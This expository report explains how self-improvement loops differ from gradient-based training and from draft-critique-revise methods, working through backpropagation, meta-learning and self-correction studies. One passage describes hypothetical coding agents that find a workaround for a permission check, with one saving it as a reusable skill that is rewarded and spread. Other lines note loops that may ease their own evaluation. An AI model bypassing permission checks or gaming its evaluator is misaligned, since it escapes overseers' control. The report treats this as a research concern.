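# How self-improvement loops differ from gradient-based training and from generate-evaluate-refine methods

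## Three ways to make an AI system better

In artificial intelligence, "self-improvement" commonly refers to three different procedures. Gradient-based training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its output fits a body of data more closely. Generate-evaluate-refine methods leave the model unchanged and improve one answer at a time by drafting, checking and revising it. In a self-improvement loop, a system helps change itself, a test determines which changes stay, and the next round starts from the changed version.

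Most of these systems are agents built on large language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once on its own. The harness is everything that turns the model into an agent: prompts, tool definitions, stored memory, and the code that controls when to call the model and when to stop. It consists of text and code, so both people and the agent can read and edit it.

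A coding agent might solve 40 of 100 programming tasks. Each task consists of a software repository, a description of a bug, and tests that pass only if the fix works.

Its developers could train it on faults paired with correct repairs. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write similar repairs. The central step is backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error. The prompts and tools stay the same. If training goes well, the agent might solve 50 of the tasks at the first attempt.

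The developers could instead let the agent try again. The agent writes a repair, runs the tests it can access, reads the error message and revises, up to five times per task. This might also raise the score to 50. But the agent does not change between tasks, so nothing it works out on task 12 carries over to task 13. If the developers allow only one attempt again, the score returns to 40.

Or they could give the agent its own source code. It reads the logs of its failures, finds that its file-editing tool often overwrites the wrong lines, and writes a better tool. A script then runs the modified agent on the tasks. If the new version solves 44, the script keeps it and the next rewrite starts from there. If it solves 38, the script discards it. After dozens of rounds, this agent may also solve 50, with its weights unchanged.

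All three routes can end at the same score, so the score alone does not reveal which procedure produced it.

### Candidates, evaluators and improvers

A candidate is a proposed new version of an answer, program or system. The incumbent is the current version, which a candidate must beat. An evaluator gives a candidate a score or verdict. Chen, Wang and Qu list proof checkers, test suites, learned reward models, language models acting as judges, and human raters as evaluators. An acceptance rule then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. In the example, the rule is to keep the version that solves more tasks.

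The improver is the procedure that proposes changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include evaluating, selecting and applying changes as well. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the narrower definition and treats the evaluator separately. The narrower definition is more useful because it helps distinguish two reasons a system's scores might rise. The system may have learned to propose better changes, or it may have made its own evaluation easier.

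*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) gives a test for distinguishing the working agent from the improvement procedure. A component belongs to the working agent if the agent uses it while carrying out a task, and to the improvement procedure if its only use is to produce or judge changes that the system retains. The script that compares 44 with 40 is clearly part of the improvement procedure. The coding agent is harder to place because it repairs other people's software and also writes its own next version.

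### Four roles for data

Every step in these procedures uses tasks or examples, and how to interpret a score depends on how else the developers used them. Training data are the examples from which an algorithm computes weight updates. Feedback data are tasks whose results the improver or the working agent may see, for example through visible tests and failure logs. Selection data are the tasks whose scores determine which candidate stays. Audit data only measure the result and do not influence any choice.

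In the tool-rewriting example, the agent gets feedback by reading its failures on the 100 tasks, and the script selects between versions using their total scores on the same tasks. After dozens of such choices, a score of 50 reflects both better tools and some tailoring to these 100 tasks. To find out how much of each, the developers need another set of tasks that neither the agent nor the script has used. *RSI-Anything* (2026) describes a protocol with this separation, which uses "update data" to build candidates and "gate data" to select among them, and reserves any audit set for final reporting.

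Data described as "held-out" may still be used for selection within a self-improvement loop. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 improves a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent uses each version's grade on a private held-out set as its selection signal. The set is held out from the research agent, but it is selection data for the loop as a whole, so measuring what the loop achieved requires tasks that were not used for selection.

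### Four questions that classify a procedure

We can compare the three methods by asking what changes, whether the change lasts beyond the task, which data are used to decide whether to keep it, and whether it also alters the part of the system that makes improvements. The answers for the coding agent are below.

| | Training on solved examples | Retrying and revising | Rewriting its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
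| What changes | The weights | The answer to one task | The harness |
| Does it last beyond the task? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which data decide whether it stays? | Training data shape each update; selection data pick the saved version to use | Feedback on the task at hand | Selection data |
| Does it reach the improver? | No, the training algorithm stays fixed | No | Yes, if the rewritten agent also writes the next rewrite |

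An improvement to an AI system lasts only if the system retains it, however long the output survives. A bug fix may stay in a repository for years, but Liu and colleagues don't count it as lasting improvement of the agent unless the revision also altered something reusable, such as weights or harness components. A temporary correction can also easily become permanent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. The first produces the unsafe response and retains nothing. The second initially differs only in saving the workaround to a file as a reusable skill, but it then receives a high task score and applies the skill in later jobs. A model trained on those jobs may also learn the shortcut.

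The data question is hard to answer neatly for training, because an ordinary training step computes an update and applies it without an acceptance test. Developers do something like an acceptance test when they save the weights at several points in a run and choose among the saved versions by their scores.

Reaching the improver is the hardest of these properties to define. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares two cases. In the ordinary case, a coding agent revises a prompt, and the system evaluates the revision on held-out coding tasks and keeps it if it is accepted. In the recursive case, the agent revises the procedure it uses to adjust its own selection rules. The old procedure adjusted the rules directly from failure counts, while the proposed one searches over several candidate rules. Scoring the agent once would provide little information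 about such a change, so the evaluation runs trial improvement cycles and assesses their results under the same external criteria and total budget.

Even then, an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out. Showing that a later improver is more effective than an earlier one requires a swap test, which runs both from the same starting system with the same budget and compares what they produce.

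### Why the names mislead

Researchers rarely classify their papers by these questions. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them posted in 2026, and found that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" cover very different aims. Researchers use the same labels for a model that rereads its draft and corrects an error as for an agent that rewrites its own code.

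They replace this vocabulary with two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its policy through training (340), its evaluator (318), or the process of AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who validates the improvement. A person may review each change or audit the outcomes of an automatic signal, or no person may be involved. The counts are good enough to show where the activity is, but they are approximate because the papers were classified mainly by keyword rules, with a single annotator making corrections, and because, by the authors' estimate, about 54 of the 379 papers in the supplementary search are off topic.

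The deployment category includes both revising an answer and rewriting the harness, although the question of whether a change lasts separates them. Within the category, the paper reflects this difference by ordering methods according to how long the improvement lasts.

The survey's main division is instead between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which modifies the system together with the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the surveyed papers describe the bounded kind. The division is useful for safety because a loop that can rewrite its own definition of "better" may drift in any direction. But it does not fully correspond to the question about the improver. A coding agent that gets better at rewriting itself, while every version is scored on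 the same external test suite, has changed the machinery of improvement but kept the fixed evaluator.

The word "self" is also ambiguous. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside teacher models, verifiers and reward models, so long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, with no philosophical implications, to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself. Neither definition specifies whether the thing that proposes the changes is also the thing that changes.

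### From proof to testing

The idea is much older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In this argument, he did not explain how a machine would recognise that a new design was better than the old one.

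Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer, which is that the machine must prove it. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that starts with two pieces of software, an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The initial code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, for example

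$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ the present moment and $T$ the end of the machine's life. $E_{\mu}$ is the expectation under a possibly unknown distribution $\mu$ of environmental responses. Utility is therefore the machine's expected total reward from now on.

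The proof searcher goes through programs that would rewrite the machine's code, each paired with a candidate proof about it. It looks for a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the proof has to show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber derives from this that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

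However, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine may miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

For present-day agents, the practical obstacle to a proof is that no one knows how to write axioms that capture whether a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect of even this apparently obvious gain depends on the tasks and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system therefore drops the proof and runs each modified agent on a coding benchmark.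 Over 80 rounds, with the model's weights frozen, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which spans several programming languages.

In practice, researchers turned to benchmarks because they can evaluate changes that no one could prove beneficial. But benchmarks lack the guarantee of a proof, which would cover all the consequences of a rewrite for as long as the axioms hold. A benchmark run covers only a sample of tasks on one occasion and provides no direct evidence about the next rewrite. To fill that gap, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that scores better on coding should also be better at improving itself, since rewriting its own code is a coding task. The agent could not modify the outermost procedure, a fixed process that maintains the archive of past agents and chooses which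 of them to modify next.

### Two uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Broadly, the term covers any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version for later tasks and further modifications. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. Under their definition, the coding agent that rewrites its tools qualifies once a second round builds on the first. More narrowly, the term covers only systems that change whatever produces their improvements. Liu and colleagues use this narrower definition. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) also uses it and finds few systems that make such a change, although one of its figures applies the term to the broader loop.

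The term "recursive self-improvement" has other meanings. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from six decades. In one of them, written for the AI company Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to using the term whenever AI automates AI research, and would reserve it for a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on.

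How much work counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Among studies with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted 90 that apply the label to their own systems and 26 that claim a better improver. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a self-improvement loop whose changes also make the improver better. A loop that keeps producing better agents while its improver stays the same, or changes without getting better, is a self-improvement loop but not a recursive one.

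## Gradient-based training and what it holds fixed

Gradient-based training repeats one short calculation many thousands of times. The model makes a prediction for a training example, and a loss function measures the error as a single number, the loss. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and an update rule moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

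### One training step

Suppose a model multiplies its input $x$ by a single weight $w$ to make a prediction. The weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the target is 6, so the correct weight is 3. The loss is half the squared error.

1. The model predicts $wx = 1 \times 2 = 2$.
2. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-6)^2 = 8$.
3. The chain rule gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. It is the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction, $2 - 6 = -4$, times the rate at which the prediction changes with the weight, which is $x = 2$. The result is $-8$, and the minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss.
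4. The update rule subtracts the gradient times a step size, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is $1 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.8$.

When the weight is 1.8, the model predicts 3.6 and the gradient is $-4.8$, so the next step raises the weight to 2.28 and the one after that to 2.568. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 3.

Real networks chain many such operations together, and backpropagation applies the chain rule across all of them without repeating work. If $w$ is back at 1 and the model multiplies $wx$ by a second weight, $v = 1.5$, the prediction is 3 and the error is $-3$. The algorithm works backward from the loss. It first computes the gradient for $v$ by multiplying the error by $wx$, which gives $-3 \times 2 = -6$. To get the gradient for $w$, it multiplies the error by $v$, which gives $-4.5$, and then by $x$, which gives $-9$. Both gradients reuse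 the error from the output, so a single backward pass computes both, as it would for a billion weights.

A procedure that can only score whole candidates has to find the slope by experiment. It could try $w = 1.1$, where the loss is 7.22 instead of 8, and infer that a larger weight is better. For one weight, this works almost as well as computing the gradient. For a billion weights, measuring each slope separately takes a billion extra evaluations, while backpropagation obtains a direction of change for every weight from a single example. Computing the full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) gives the general result, known as the cheap gradient principle, that this ratio has an upper limit that does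 not depend on the number of parameters. The drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015).

Gradient-based training requires a usable derivative at every step between the weights and the loss. The coding agent's test suite does not provide one, because each test only passes or fails. Replacing a file-editing tool is also a discrete change, so there is no gradient to follow.

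Even where a gradient exists, it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.25 moves the weight to 3 in a single step, while a rate of 0.5 moves it to 5, then back to 1, and it never settles. The gradient at the starting point is $-8$ in both cases, so it doesn't determine which learning rate to use, and someone has to choose one before training starts.

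### What stays the same from the first step to the last

Training changes only the weights. Developers choose the data, the loss function, the update rule and the architecture, which is the arrangement of operations that use the weights, including the number of layers.

Many training runs lower the learning rate as they go, and Adam, a widely used update rule, adjusts its steps according to past gradients, but these changes follow formulas that people wrote beforehand. The training examples can also change. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, the model's own behaviour generates the examples, and a language model can also train on tasks and answers that it produced. The procedure for collecting and scoring these examples usually stays fixed.

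The last step of a long training run uses the same update rule as the first, so the training procedure doesn't improve even if the model becomes far more capable.

### The outer loop that people run by hand

Developers need more than one training run to choose those fixed parts well, so they divide their data into three sets. The training set is used as training data, the validation set as selection data, and the test set as audit data.

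Regularization shows why developers need separate validation data. It penalizes large weights to discourage a model from fitting chance patterns in its training examples. If developers chose the penalty's strength by its effect on the training error, they would set it to zero, because any penalty makes those examples harder to fit. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the general reason for separating validation data from training data, and adds that reusing the validation set can lead to overfitting to that set as well.

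In a typical project, a developer trains a model with three learning rates, compares the validation scores and keeps the best. With that learning rate fixed, the developer tries a different way of cleaning the data, trains again, and keeps the change if the score rises. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) describe this practice as optimizing a function whose input is a complete training setup and whose output is a score for the resulting model. Even a grid search over standard options is an algorithm for raising that score, but a very limited one, since every evaluation requires a training run and a pool of $n$ examples alone allows $2^n$ different training sets.

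Ordinary model development therefore contains an outer loop. The training setup is the candidate, the best setup so far is the incumbent, the evaluator produces the validation score, and the developer is the improver. A self-improvement loop automates this search, which people have long run by hand.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* directly compares an automated loop with human development. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent from an eight-day run matched or exceeded a production agent that the same company's staff had developed over two years. The loop still relied on those two years of work, because the production agent was the outer agent that wrote the changes.

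A developer who finds a validation score suspicious can investigate it, repair the benchmark or change the goal, whereas a loop with a fixed acceptance rule keeps whatever scores highest.

### Using gradients in the outer loop

The outer loop does not have to work by trial and error. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, set it out as one optimization problem nested inside another:

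$$\min_{\lambda} E(w_\lambda, \lambda) \quad \text{where} \quad w_\lambda \in \arg\min_{u} L_\lambda(u).$$

The inner problem is to find weights $w_\lambda$ that minimize the training loss $L_\lambda$ under settings $\lambda$, called hyperparameters or outer parameters. The outer problem is to find the settings for which the trained weights have the lowest validation loss $E$. Researchers call this structure bilevel optimization.

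Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Franceschi and colleagues replace it with a set number of training steps. Each step is differentiable with respect to the weights and the settings, so the chain rule can be applied backward from the validation loss, through the training run, to the settings. The resulting hypergradient gives a direction of change for each setting.

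The one-weight example is small enough to do this by hand. Let the outer parameter be the learning rate $\eta$, and let training consist of one step, after which the weight is $1 + 8\eta$. Take a validation example with input 1 and target 3. The validation loss is

$$E(\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 8\eta - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{d\eta} = 8(8\eta - 2).$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the derivative is $-9.6$, so a higher learning rate would lower the validation loss. An outer step of size 0.01 raises $\eta$ to 0.196, and a second raises it to about 0.231. With further steps, $\eta$ approaches 0.25, where one training step lands exactly on 3. Someone also had to choose the outer step size of 0.01.

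Gradient-based hyperparameter tuning is attractive because it scales. Franceschi and colleagues report that random search had handled a few dozen hyperparameters and model-based search a few hundred, while gradient methods could tune about as many hyperparameters as the network has weights. They also prove that, under several assumptions, the solutions of the approximate problem converge to those of the exact one as the number of training steps grows. One assumption is that the inner problem has a single best solution for each choice of hyperparameters. Deep networks generally violate this assumption, and training may then settle on weights with a worse validation loss than others that fit the training data equally well.

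Engstrom and colleagues made the method work on much larger training runs. Storing every intermediate value would take terabytes even for a toy problem in recognizing handwritten digits, so their algorithm saves a few states and reruns stretches of training to recover the rest. With one choice of parameters, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 30 stored states and four passes through training. Standard training routines often gave infinite gradients, so they also had to modify the routines until the outcome varied smoothly with the settings, which slightly reduced accuracy.

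They then used the method on one of the fixed parts, the data. The outer parameters were the number of times each candidate example appeared in the training set. In a public competition to select data for an image-and-text model, the method roughly doubled the previous best improvement over unfiltered data. Compared with fine-tuning a small language model on all the data, it raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning benchmark and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a knowledge benchmark. When the outer parameters were a learning rate schedule, the result only matched a grid search. The language model data-selection runs also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because they had 270,679 adjustable counts and only a handful of examples to define the target.

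### Learned starting points and learned optimizers

Researchers tune hyperparameters to get a good model. In meta-learning, they train many models on many tasks to find outer parameters that will work on new tasks, and they can discard the individual models.

The outer parameters can be the initial weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) starts from shared weights $\theta$, takes a gradient step on a task's loss to get adapted weights $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$, and measures the loss of $\theta'$ on new data from the same task. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to lower that second loss across many tasks. The resulting $\theta$ may do poorly on every task before adaptation, as long as it improves quickly after a step or two. The inner step doesn't use the new data, but the outer loop trains on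 them, so a fair measurement needs whole tasks that neither loop has used.

The update rule can be learned too. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written formula with a small recurrent network, which takes the gradient for one weight and its own memory of earlier steps, and outputs the change to that weight. The same network is used for every weight. On a small digit classifier, it clearly outperformed Adam and other standard rules, even when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. But it no longer worked well when the classifier used a different activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit. The researchers trained the recurrent network with Adam, using a learning rate chosen by random search.

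Transfer to large models remained the main difficulty for years. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that an earlier learned optimizer, VeLO, took 4,000 months of processor time to train and still failed on models above 600 million parameters. The Celo2 optimizer trained for 4.5 GPU hours on tiny image classifiers and was competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger. Part of the reason is that the learned rule leaves out the learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately by trying seven values for each task.

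Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice. Their improved training method produced a rule that beat Muon, a strong hand-designed optimizer, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Like Moudgil and colleagues, they estimate the outer gradient from scores because backpropagation through long training runs gives unreliable values. The outer objective has also moved closer to what developers want from training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) divides the held-out loss after each update by its starting value, which rewards a rule for progress that carries over to other data.

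### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In the most ambitious case, the outer loop learns the loss itself. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually train an agent to predict something that people have defined, such as the total future reward from a given position, and use hand-written equations to turn those predictions and the rewards into updates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) showed that an outer loop could learn both what to predict and how to learn from it. The learned rule achieved non-trivial results on Atari video games after training only on toy environments.

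Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version, called DiscoRL, in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper. Each agent outputs its choice of action together with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the equations. It reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent's outputs, which is why *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up experiment, calls it a learned "teacher". The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

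The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. Hundreds of agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform, computes a meta-gradient (how to change the meta-network's weights to improve the agents' performance), and updates the weights. Researchers can then use the finished rule to train new agents.

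The researchers produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, by adding two more collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They found that the rules matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that performance increased with the number and diversity of the training environments. Some of the initially meaningless predictions also came to signal large upcoming rewards, and others how varied the agent's future actions would be.

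*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed objectives on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter, but Disco103 was trained on the first two. Performance in environments outside a rule's training set is better evidence that the rule is general. These environments are ProcGen and DMLab-30 for Disco57, and Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban for both rules. Oh and colleagues report good performance in them, even though their observations and available actions were radically different from those in training.

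People still supplied the environments, the rewards and the method for computing meta-gradients. *GREMLIN* tries to remove the need for people to supply environments by training a rule on sixteen randomly generated ones instead of games. It is not yet clear whether this can produce a competitive rule.

### Why gradients do not mark the boundary

Whether a method uses gradients does not determine whether it is training or self-improvement. DiscoRL uses gradients in both loops and changes the rule by which agents learn. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes its system as bilevel optimization, but that system selects rewritten programs by score and uses no gradient in its outer loop. Methods that revise text have also adopted terms from training. Zhou and colleagues describe SkillAdam, named after the Adam optimizer, which edits an agent's written instructions and adjusts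 how much text may change, permitting smaller edits when the gains from the last revision varied widely between cases.

DiscoRL falls short of a self-improvement loop for a different reason. A procedure the researchers wrote turns the agents' experience into changes, and the discovered rule never updates the meta-network that contains it. If it did, and later rounds built on the result, the system would help change itself, even though every step would still use gradients.

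## Generate, evaluate and refine with the model unchanged

A model that fails at its first attempt may succeed at its third with the same weights. Generate-evaluate-refine methods therefore use more computation on a single answer, which Yang and colleagues call inference refinement. Two papers from 2023 gave the method its standard forms. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft, and in Reflexion, an agent retries a task with notes on what went wrong.

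### Draft, critique, revision, stop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one language model with three different prompts.

1. The first prompt contains the task and a few worked examples, and the model writes a draft.
2. The second prompt contains the draft and asks for feedback that points to a specific fault and suggests a concrete remedy.
3. The third prompt contains the task, the earlier drafts and the feedback on them, and the model writes a new version.
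4. The loop returns to the second step until the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed, or until it reaches a limit of four rounds.

For example, when asked for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$, the model writes a loop that adds them one at a time. It then gives itself feedback that the loop is slow and a formula would be better, and revises the program to compute $N(N+1)/2$ directly.

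The basic algorithm has no rule for rejecting a revision, so it returns the last one even if an earlier draft was better. Madaan and colleagues found that quality could fall between rounds on tasks with several criteria, such as inventing an acronym. For those tasks, they had the model score each version and used the scores to choose one.

The gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while the share of maths problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model could rarely find errors in calculations. On 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to 5 points or more. Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. On a task that required rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, ChatGPT scored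 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a short note about what to do differently. Before trying again, the actor reads the notes in its memory, which usually holds only one to three. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt.

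Reflexion tested its agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In the best version, a hand-written rule evaluated each attempt and flagged it if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 consecutive trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An otherwise identical agent that retried without notes on its earlier failures stopped improving after the sixth trial.

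### What remains when the task ends

The only lasting result of Self-Refine is a finished answer. Chen, Wang and Qu write that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends". The drafts and feedback are only text in a prompt, so the next task starts with the same model and the same three prompts.

Reflexion is closer to a self-improvement loop because its notes last from one attempt to the next. But the notes are about the current task and help with further attempts at it. If the agent kept them and used them for other tasks, its harness would have changed.

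### Revising without outside feedback

Neither paper established how much of the gain came from the model's own judgement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, began by reproducing gains like those reported in earlier work. On grade-school maths problems, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.3%. But this setup used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

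Without the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell instead of rising. Two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right. Reflexion's question-answering experiment had the same weakness as the earlier maths results because it also graded each attempt against the correct answer.

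"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" describes two further ways in which self-correction can look better than it is. First, a poor initial prompt can leave room for improvement that a better prompt would remove. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that required fitting 20 to 30 given concepts into a sentence. With a more informative initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1. Second, self-correction may be compared with a method that generates fewer responses. Several copies of a model debating maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

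These experiments used models from 2023. Later work has mostly asked when revision helps, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple way to think about it. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

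Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on the grade-school maths problems. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right answers wrong. Because most of its initial answers were wrong, accuracy rose by 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points, and one that started at about 65% would neither gain nor lose.

Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks, giving 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them. The results were worst on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Stronger instructions to reconsider lowered accuracy further, because the additional answers they spoiled outnumbered the additional answers they corrected.

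The harm rate depends heavily on how easily a model can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Self-correction removed 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On two sets of difficult reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, it turned up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. These results are good evidence that unaided revision can work, and they qualify the title of Huang and colleagues' paper. However, the study compared revision with a single answer rather than with several independent ones, so it does not establish that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

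Most requests for revision concern text that can't be checked so mechanically. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) used checklists to grade 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and gave the models up to five turns. Even the leading models of 2025 barely improved when they had to find their own faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, to reach 31.3%. When the prompt listed the checklist items an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The same checklist determined the final score, so the model was given the exact grading criteria it had missed. Even so, the results show that the models could make corrections once they were told what to fix, but could not identify those corrections alone.

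Chen, Wang and Qu single out a study of what unaided revision changes in literary translation. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested nine models on seven language pairs, with up to four rounds of revision. Professional translators then assessed the work of four of the models. Simply asking for a better translation raised the overall score of all four, by 4.4 to 12.2 points. The gains came mainly from fluency, style and terminology, and the accuracy score fell for three of the four.

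Human editors tend to find and fix doubtful passages, but the models were no more likely to change words translated with low confidence than other words, so their edits did not look like error correction. A weak model revising a strong model's translation lowered the score from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round, while the strong model revising the weak one's work raised it from 64.8 to 83.1. Tan and colleagues infer that a model rewrites a draft toward the text it would itself prefer. This makes a translation read better but gives the model no new information about what the original meant.

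Running a program supplies new information. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the effect of that information from the effect of trying again. The experiment used 290 pairs of a programming task and a small model, where the model had failed the task in all eight earlier attempts. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed both the public and the hidden tests.

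| What the model saw before trying again | Pairings solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic text in the format of test results | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |

Real test results clearly helped more than filler, although the opposite was true in a small separate sample. But they only brought the model's performance back to the level it reached by starting afresh. Seeing the failed program seems to have hurt performance, though İşcan notes that the longer prompt may account for part of this. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in current coding agents, which may use error messages much better. Even so, a claim that feedback helps needs a comparison with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute, and many studies lack one.

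### How the evaluator limits the gain

Fresh attempts are only useful if something can pick out the right one. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, the tries are independent, and it gets eight of them. Choosing an answer at random leaves the accuracy at 30%. A perfect checker stops at the first right answer, so the system fails only if all eight are wrong:

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94.$$

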